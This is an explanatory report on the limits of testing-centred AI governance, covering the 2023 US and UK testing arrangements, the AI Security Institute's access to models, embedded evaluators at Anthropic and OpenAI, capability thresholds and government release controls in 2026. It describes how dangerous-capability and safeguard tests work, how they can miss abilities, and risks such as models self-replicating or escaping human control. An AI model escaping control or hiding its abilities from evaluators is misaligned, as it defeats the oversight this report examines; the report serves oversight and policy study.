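# Risks left unaddressed by testing-centred AI governance

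## The testing arrangements of 2023 and what they assumed

Testing-centred AI governance addresses severe AI risks mainly by examining advanced models, usually before their developers release them. It took shape in 2023, when the American and British governments and a small group of companies chose testing as their main safeguard against dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. The tests apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. A developer releases a model by making it available outside the company, either as a service or as downloadable weights, the numerical parameters that determine the model's output.

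Nearly all of this testing was voluntary. Companies agreed to run tests and give some outsiders access, but they still decided what to do with the results. People have disagreed ever since about how much safety this arrangement can provide. For *Under the radar?* (2024), Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. It concluded that evaluations are useful but on their own "not sufficient for determining the safety" of models or the products built on them.

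### What an evaluation is

An evaluation, or test, is a structured attempt to find out what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers do this by giving the model tasks or attacking its safeguards, two quite different exercises.

A dangerous-capability test measures an ability that could do harm in the wrong hands. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a review by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its first year of testing, explains a common format. Evaluators hide a "flag", typically a short string of text, in a target computer system. They wrap the model in software that gives it tools and helps it recover from errors, then set it to find the flag. A program can score the attempt, since the model either produces the flag or doesn't, and evaluators can make the task harder by adding steps. Success is solid evidence of hacking skill, but failure is weaker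 evidence than it looks, because AISI found that performance could vary greatly between branches of hacking. A poor result in one branch therefore revealed little about the others.

A safeguard test assumes the model has a dangerous ability and checks whether an attacker could use it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, planned one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Experts on weapons and cybersecurity would work with skilled prompters to attack the model under realistic conditions, with its refusal training and misuse detection in place. Anthropic expected this to take "at least many dozens of hours" for each topic. The model would pass if the experts failed to extract anything that significantly enabled a catastrophe.

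A model that refuses every question about pathogens may have excellent safeguards, but its refusals don't show how much virology it knows. Anthropic warned its own staff against mistaking such refusals for a lack of capability. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on versions of a model with and without safeguards, and to fine-tune some versions (train them further on a smaller dataset) for the particular misuse being tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing both sets of results, because the unprotected model is the worst case that everyone else has to prepare for.

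Tests also differ a good deal in how long they take. The AI Security Institute estimated that automated question sets take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up. Full attacks by experts take several weeks, as do experiments that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. The institute planned to start with the quick tests and move to the longer ones if something worrying turned up. This left open whether a quick test might miss what a longer one would catch, which the institute itself listed as an unsolved scientific question.

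The AI products people use combine a model with filters, instructions, an interface and perhaps access to the web or to other software. A tutoring app and a coding assistant may run on the same model but carry quite different risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no agreement on whether "evaluation" means only testing a model and its outputs or also includes studying a product in use and its effects on people. Its researchers noted that small changes to a product can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. The 2023 arrangements dealt mostly with models, sometimes together with the developer's own safeguards.

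### How testing became the main safeguard

The idea behind the 2023 testing arrangements came from research. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues made an early case, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, for testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results to inform decisions about training and deployment. They called such tests necessary "but not sufficient" and listed their weaknesses, including the risk that people would trust the results too much.

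In July the White House published eight voluntary commitments by several leading companies, under the title *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Companies promised to have both staff and outsiders do this for every major public release, with attention to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-replication, and social harms such as discrimination. They also promised to report publicly on the tests they ran. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to GPT-4 and Claude 2, the best-known models of that summer. None of the eight specified a test result that would oblige a company to withhold a model. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

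In September, Anthropic published the first company framework built on capability thresholds, which tied test results to consequences as earlier arrangements had not. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. Anthropic borrowed the scheme from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached that level before the matching protections were in place.

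Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as if they were more computing power, and also every three months. It aimed to set its warning line a factor of six below the level it feared, so a model just under the line at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be short of the danger. This scheme is sensible as long as evaluators can tell how capable the model is at each test.

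OpenAI followed in December with four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Its staff would grade each from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The later edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced that ceiling on deployment with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk.

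Between those two company documents came the only part of the 2023 package with legal force. On 30 October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which drew on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defence. Companies that developed, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" had to give the federal government three kinds of information:

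- their current and planned training, and how they protected it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, these duties applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that capacity would take about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

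The order's reporting section required companies to disclose information to the Commerce Department but gave the department no power to delay a model. Until the government's standards agency, NIST, issued guidance, the duty on tests covered only the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a short list of dangers, so a company that had conducted none had no results to hand over. The order went further than the voluntary commitments in other ways. It covered models still in training, and it counted a model as dual-use even if the developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses. It also dealt at length with workers, civil rights and privacy, so testing was never its only purpose.

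The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The law firm DWT explains that his own order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and includes a statement that it does not create a licensing system.

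### Bletchley and the founding of AISI

Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit produced two texts with different signatories. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of frontier AI and mentions testing as one measure among several. The government recorded a separate agreement on testing in *Safety Testing* (2023). The parties to that agreement were ten countries (China was not among them), the European Union, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

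In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. He said governments and companies would now test new models together before release, and Britain and the United States would each set up an institute able to do so. He said the summit had shown that governments had "the political will and the capability to control this technology".

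The British institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), promised much less. It says that the institute (AISI) "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions, and would not aim to designate any system as "safe". The glossary adds that an evaluation "does not constitute a pass/fail test". AISI grew out of a government taskforce with an initial £100 million, and it planned to examine four things: abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and signs that a system might escape control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit.

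In the same document, the UK government cautioned that evaluations "may not be able to fully understand the limits of capabilities" or assure anyone that safeguards work, and that they might have fundamental limitations as a way to assess risk. Ministers did expect them to lead to better-informed decisions and provide some early warning. After a year of testing, the AI Security Institute still thought the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

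The institute, the first public body created to test frontier AI, also began work with no legal right to access the models it was supposed to test. Leading companies had pledged to give the earlier taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute.

### Six assumptions

Nobody in 2023 wrote down the full case for relying on tests, but it must be roughly that testers examine a model and find any danger, somebody acts on the finding, and the public is then safe from that model. Testing can be the main safeguard against severe harm only if six things are true.

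1. Testers get the model in time and in enough depth. A thorough examination takes weeks, and some of it requires fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards, which testers of an unreleased model can do only with the developer's help.

2. A bad result leads to action. Somebody has to delay, restrict or repair the model, even when a competitor is about to launch and the finding is open to dispute.

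3. The version that testers examine is the version that people will use. New tools, further training or a better way of running the model can all change what it is able to do.

4. Exposure to harm begins at release. A test on the eve of release comes too late if the model has already done damage inside the company, or if a thief has already copied the weights.

5. The test would reveal the danger if it were there. This is a much stronger claim than that tests sometimes find dangers, which nobody disputes.

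6. The dangers that matter lie in the single model, and they are the ones testers look for. Some harms fall outside every test in use. Others may come from many systems interacting, with no fault in any one of them.

The designers of the 2023 arrangements did not claim all six, and some designers denied several in print. Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet "truly upper-bound the capabilities" of such models. It also treated mere possession of a powerful model as a source of risk, because someone might steal the model or it might escape during internal use. Its policy did not cover harm from broader social processes. OpenAI called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive". The UK government's guide for companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), suggested new risk assessments when a developer fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools, and expressed doubt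 that any predefined set of tests would detect all the risks reliably enough. The Bletchley testing statement called for tests both before and after deployment.

The policy papers of 2023 acknowledged that tests may miss something. But such a warning protects nobody unless another measure catches what the tests miss, and most of the other measures were also voluntary. The British guide offered nine processes for companies to consider, from security controls to monitoring for misuse, and the UK government stressed that it was not mandating any combination of them. Shevlane and colleagues feared "risky models being deployed under a false sense of security", which can happen even when every document warns of the limits of testing.

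An earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), listed assumptions that must hold before a reassuring test result deserves confidence. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant routes to harm and drawn out the model's full ability (known as elicitation). Any harmless stand-in for a dangerous task must also be a step that the dangerous task requires. If a model could make a weapon by a route that skips that step, its failure at the stand-in is very weak evidence that it cannot make the weapon. These assumptions concern whether a result is sound. The list of six is longer because a safeguard also needs somebody who can obtain the model and somebody who will act on the result.

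### Three kinds of gap

Any of these assumptions may fail because of a lack of authority, scope or knowledge. To see how these reasons differ, suppose that government testers examine a model before its release, and it later helps someone make a dangerous pathogen.

The testers may have found the ability and told the company, which released the model anyway. Or they may have asked for another month and not been given it. In both cases the gap is in authority, because either nobody outside the company could demand access to the model or nobody had stop power, the legal authority to delay, restrict, forbid or withdraw it.

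Testing can also have a gap of scope, where testers have all the power they want but examine the wrong version of a model, examine it at the wrong time, or test for the wrong harm. For example, they might examine a model in March, and in May the company might connect it to software for designing proteins. Or they might have good tests for hacking but none for biology.

In the last variant, the testers had the right version of the model, tested it on the right subject and had the power to stop its release. The model failed their biology tests because they did not know which prompts would bring out its ability in the subject.

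*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sorts the gaps similarly, into tests that omit relevant abilities, capabilities that stay undetected, and accurate results that other priorities override. In practice the gaps overlap, since testers with poor access will also know less, but they need different remedies. A legislature can close a gap in authority by passing a law. Testers can narrow a gap in scope by testing later versions, internal uses and neglected harms, though they may have no single model to examine when a harm arises from interactions among many systems.

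Behavioural tests can establish that a model has an ability, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such tests cannot establish that it lacks one. This gap in knowledge is harder to close than a lack of access or power, because a regulator with complete access to a model and full power to stop it would still have this problem.

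## Testing that depends on the developer's consent

In Britain, testers can examine a frontier model before its release only if the developer lets them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute (AISI) still has no legal power to make a company share a model. Only new legislation could change that. Testers therefore rely on the developer's goodwill for timely and sufficiently deep access.

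A tester who works by consent may lack any of four things:

- **A right to the model.** The developer can refuse, or can end an arrangement that has run for years.
- **Enough time.** A developer that hands over a model five days before launch has granted access, but has also ruled out most of the slower tests.
- **Enough depth.** Testers may need a version of the model without its safeguards, as well as training records, internal test results and conversations with staff.
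- **Freedom to publish.** A tester may learn something alarming and be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

A tester may have access to a model, the capacity to test it, or the freedom to publish its findings without having all three. In autumn 2026, evaluators working inside Anthropic saw a great deal but had to leave much of it out of their public report. That same autumn, AISI had the staff and tools to test new American models but could not get access to them.

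### How AISI gained access and lost it

In April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models and that neither had let AISI test them first. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without AISI testing them, though its co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with the institute on how such testing might be possible. Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

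It isn't clear that anyone had broken a promise. Rishi Sunak had spoken at Bletchley as if joint testing before release were settled, but the published summary of the agreement did not plainly commit any company to give its future models to AISI. The companies also had ordinary reasons to be cautious about giving early access. An outsider who sees a model early may leak its features or launch date, or show it misbehaving. Outside testing also takes work. Anthropic said its early collaboration with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had needed considerable scientific and engineering support from its staff.

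By the summer of 2026 AISI had much better access to models. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, reported in August that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to share models with AISI before release, and that the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body that could examine it. Within a week the institute publicly warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the American government was "very robust".

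Meanwhile, that government had begun deciding who could use new models. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting a release at the Trump administration's request, and hours later Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from either developer, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

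The policy began to affect AISI in September. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and did not give it to the institute. The company said it was working with the American government to widen access, including to international partners, as quickly as possible. Then on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

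The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

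On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) records that Reuters asked Trump's representatives and both companies about the change and got no immediate reply. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the gap between the two newspaper reports, but it probably lasted longer because AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1.

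The American reason had some merit, because a model that is very good at hacking endangers every system with an unrepaired flaw, and a government may well want to repair its own systems before more people handle the model. But even a short delay can make a tester miss the chance to test a model before release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Opus 5.5 launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. A reversal in October would come too late for a pre-release test of a model that was already on sale.

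As far as the press reports show, the White House made a request rather than issuing an order. The companies had no legal duty to AISI that they could have cited as a reason to refuse.

### Days where there used to be weeks

Even when a company grants access, it decides how much. In July 2026, some testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they had far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The company caps how fast they can send requests, so they soon reach the limit and can't finish a large evaluation before launch.

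A few days may be enough to run an automated set of questions, but hardly enough for a sustained attack by experts. Short access therefore pushes testers towards quick tests, which are the most likely to need follow-up.

Some obstacles to testing are financial and would remain even if testers had a right of access to models. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that he had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

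How deeply outsiders can test a model also depends on its developer. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in October that reproducing another tester's result may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Developers of closed models have strong commercial and security reasons not to share weights, so outsiders may be unable to check a published result.

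### Goodwill and what testers report

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing windows and limited connections.

Depending on a developer for access could lead testers to soften their findings, even if no one threatens them. Suppose a tester finds in March that a new model gives useful help with a pathogen, but only in a few of many attempts. The tester could fairly call this result alarming or inconclusive, but has a reason to choose "inconclusive" if it wants to examine the company's next model in June. The same pressure may also have an earlier effect, on which awkward experiments testers propose or which testers companies invite.

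It is hard to know how often testers soften their findings, because a softened finding looks just like a cautious one. Public funding doesn't remove the pressure to do so. AISI doesn't need the companies' fees, but much of its standing comes from seeing models that others can't.

Some evidence points the other way. AISI's warning about Mythos did not serve Anthropic's interests, and METR (2026) said publicly in May that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Both testers continued to work with the company.

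Testing by consent has also made models safer. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests of this kind. The institute would have achieved none of these substantial results if companies had shut it out. But consent should work best for findings like these, because a company that learns of a hole in its safeguards usually wants to close it and can often do so without delaying its launch. A finding that required months of delay would strain the institute's relationship with the company much more.

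Voluntary access can also be extensive. Although no law required them to take part, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access included the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

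### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. By the end of November both companies had outside evaluators working inside them, known as embedded evaluators, but the terms differed considerably.

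Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes reports that the team's six members have company desks and equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators who see the full evidence can give the public reasoned conclusions. One of its criteria for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company.

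OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Apollo's team of six would stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff would have six weeks from early December.

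| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Veto | Anthropic has none over METR's findings | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, though in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
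| Delay | METR published its first report a week after its on-site work ended | OpenAI may ask for time before publication, including time to fix what assessors find |

OpenAI's terms on delay had a precedent in its principles for assessors, which Constantin (2026) described in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Those principles included time to repair a problem before anyone published it. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time, which makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit but less sense for a finding about the company's own conduct, which nobody outside can exploit.

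The most detailed account of OpenAI's terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the individual staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and stay out of the published report. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

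Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which contain an unusual rule about conversations. If an OpenAI employee mentions that a team skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but thought it fell well short of Altman's pledge.

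In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, similarly complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to people it had not approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

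Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they still allowed it to keep a good deal from the public. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and taken no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. But to avoid speeding up other developers, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

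METR had the right to disclose this, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That right is valuable because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. How much trust METR deserves therefore matters more than it would if anyone could check its evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR deserves little confidence as an overseer. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff for the task, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

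METR publicly criticised Anthropic in May, which counts against the suspicion that friendship has silenced it. The objection that Anthropic can revoke the arrangement is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic seems to accept that the arrangement needs public backing, since it has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

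### A legal right of access

On 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated British regulator that could compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when harms were identified, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised AISI's technical capacity but objected that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action.

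A power to compel access would remove the developer's right to refuse. Parliament could also set a minimum testing period, list the versions and records that a company must supply, and protect the tester's freedom to publish. Depth of access would be the hardest to secure by law, because testers need the company's engineers to explain how a model works and why a test has failed, and an unwilling company can answer slowly and offer no information beyond what testers request.

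A bigger obstacle is that some developers are based abroad. Google DeepMind is based in London, where a British regulator could enforce an order fairly easily. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Britain has power over them mainly through their British offices and customers. A duty that applied when a company offered a model in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

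A legal duty might have made a difference in September 2026 for models on sale in Britain, because the White House made only a request and a company could have replied that British law left it no choice. It could not have given that answer to a binding American order. Such orders are a realistic prospect, since the American government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Stan recounts from Bloomberg's reporting. A company that received contradictory orders from the two governments would probably obey the one with power over its headquarters. Britain could then fine the company or ban its model. A ban would keep the model from British customers, but AISI would still have nothing to test, and criminals abroad could still use the model against a British hospital.

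## A bad test result and the power to stop a release

Suppose government testers have all the access they want. A developer gives them two months with a new model without its safeguards. They find that it gives beginners real help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer thinks the testers have exaggerated the danger, and a competitor is about to launch.

The finding will reliably change what happens only if four conditions hold. A threshold agreed before the test must separate tolerable help from too much. Somebody must have a duty to act when a model crosses it. Somebody must have the authority to hold the model back over the company's objections. And the company must stand to lose more by defying that decision than it would gain by launching early.

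The 2023 arrangements gave bad test results little power to stop a release. The voluntary White House commitments set no thresholds, promised no specific response to a bad result, gave nobody the authority to block a release, and carried no sanctions. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report test results to officials, but those officials could not delay a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said from the start that it was not responsible for release decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI came closest because their policies tied thresholds to promised responses, but their own managers kept the authority over releases, and the main sanction for breaking a promise was embarrassment.

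Stronger proposals existed at the time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI then openly advocated licences for powerful models. Neither the US nor the UK government introduced them.

### How much danger is too much

Most company policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. An acceptable-risk threshold instead sets how much expected harm people will tolerate. Aviation regulators, for example, generally expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

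A simple version for AI would be to hold a model back whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. *p* is the probability of a disaster that the delay would prevent, *H* is the cost of that disaster, and *D* is the cost of the delay. If the delay costs $100 million and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, any probability above one in 10,000 justifies the delay.

No test measures *p*. Testers may learn that beginners complete more laboratory steps with the model's help than without it. To estimate the chance of an attack from this, they would have to guess how many people want to commit one, what else would stop them, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. Unlike aircraft engineers, who have decades of failure records, AI evaluators have hardly any. Companies therefore set capability thresholds, and whoever sets them judges how much risk is acceptable without having to state that judgement.

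In May 2024, leading companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to keep risks below thresholds defined in advance, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. This improved on the White House commitments, but each company still set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

### Advice, delay, conditions, bans and recalls

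An authority that can only advise tells the company what it has found, and the company decides what to do. AISI worked this way when it found weaknesses in GPT-5's safeguards, which OpenAI then fixed. Advice is often enough when a problem takes little time or money to fix.

An authority may have the power to delay a launch for a fixed time. The delay helps only if somebody uses it, for example to fix the model or secure the computer systems it could attack. An authority can also attach conditions to a release, such as limiting it to vetted customers or requiring closer monitoring, but somebody then has to check that the company meets them.

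Forbidding a release is much more drastic, because the ban has no end date and the company may lose most of what it spent on the model. Recall applies to a model that people already use. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

A weak suspicion may justify a two-week delay but hardly a ban. A regulator that could only ban models would probably hesitate until the evidence was overwhelming, so milder powers are important in practice.

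### Company promises to halt

Without a law, the closest thing to a power to stop a release is a company's promise to stop itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluator METR, compares these promises. The common elements include conditions for halting deployment, and separate conditions for halting development, if a dangerous ability appears before the matching protections are ready. The policies also cover how often companies test and how hard they try to draw out a model's full ability.

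These promises allow exceptions. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at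 which they would pause development, and a promise to halt depends most on these two details. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents.

In 2023 Anthropic made the clearest promise of this kind, a unilateral commitment to pause, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk.

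Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time magazine he worried that danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision.

Anthropic's argument is serious, and a lone pause might well achieve little. But the same reasoning applies in almost every situation where keeping the promise would have hurt the company, because a competitor is nearly always close behind.

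Companies sometimes limit a release without being forced to. In April 2026, before the American government began to intervene in releases, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave it to a handful of partners. That restraint was valuable, but Anthropic still had a product, important customers and its place at the front of the field, so the case is weaker evidence about whether a company would shelve a model altogether.

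### The voluntary review in Washington

In the summer of 2026, the American government went from having almost no part in release decisions to having a very large one, without a new law. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), compares the order with a draft from May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

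The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, determines whether a model qualifies.
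3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get the model early.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also attaches no consequence to a bad result. Since the tests concern hacking, the model in the pathogen example would be a covered model only if it were also very good at hacking.

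Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warned in June that companies could come to feel obliged to follow such a voluntary scheme, because a company that stays out when most of its industry has joined may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. They also pointed out that when the criteria are classified, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model is covered, and the public doesn't get the usual chance to comment on a federal standard.

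### De facto licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving a directive to suspend access for anyone who was not an American national. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government did not publish the directive, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive also led to Americans losing access to Fable 5, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

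The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The government had recalled a leading commercial model and attached conditions to its return in under three weeks.

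By July the administration was also deciding who could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' version of a CNBC story. In the same article, a White House official denied that the administration provided approvals for private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House called participation voluntary.

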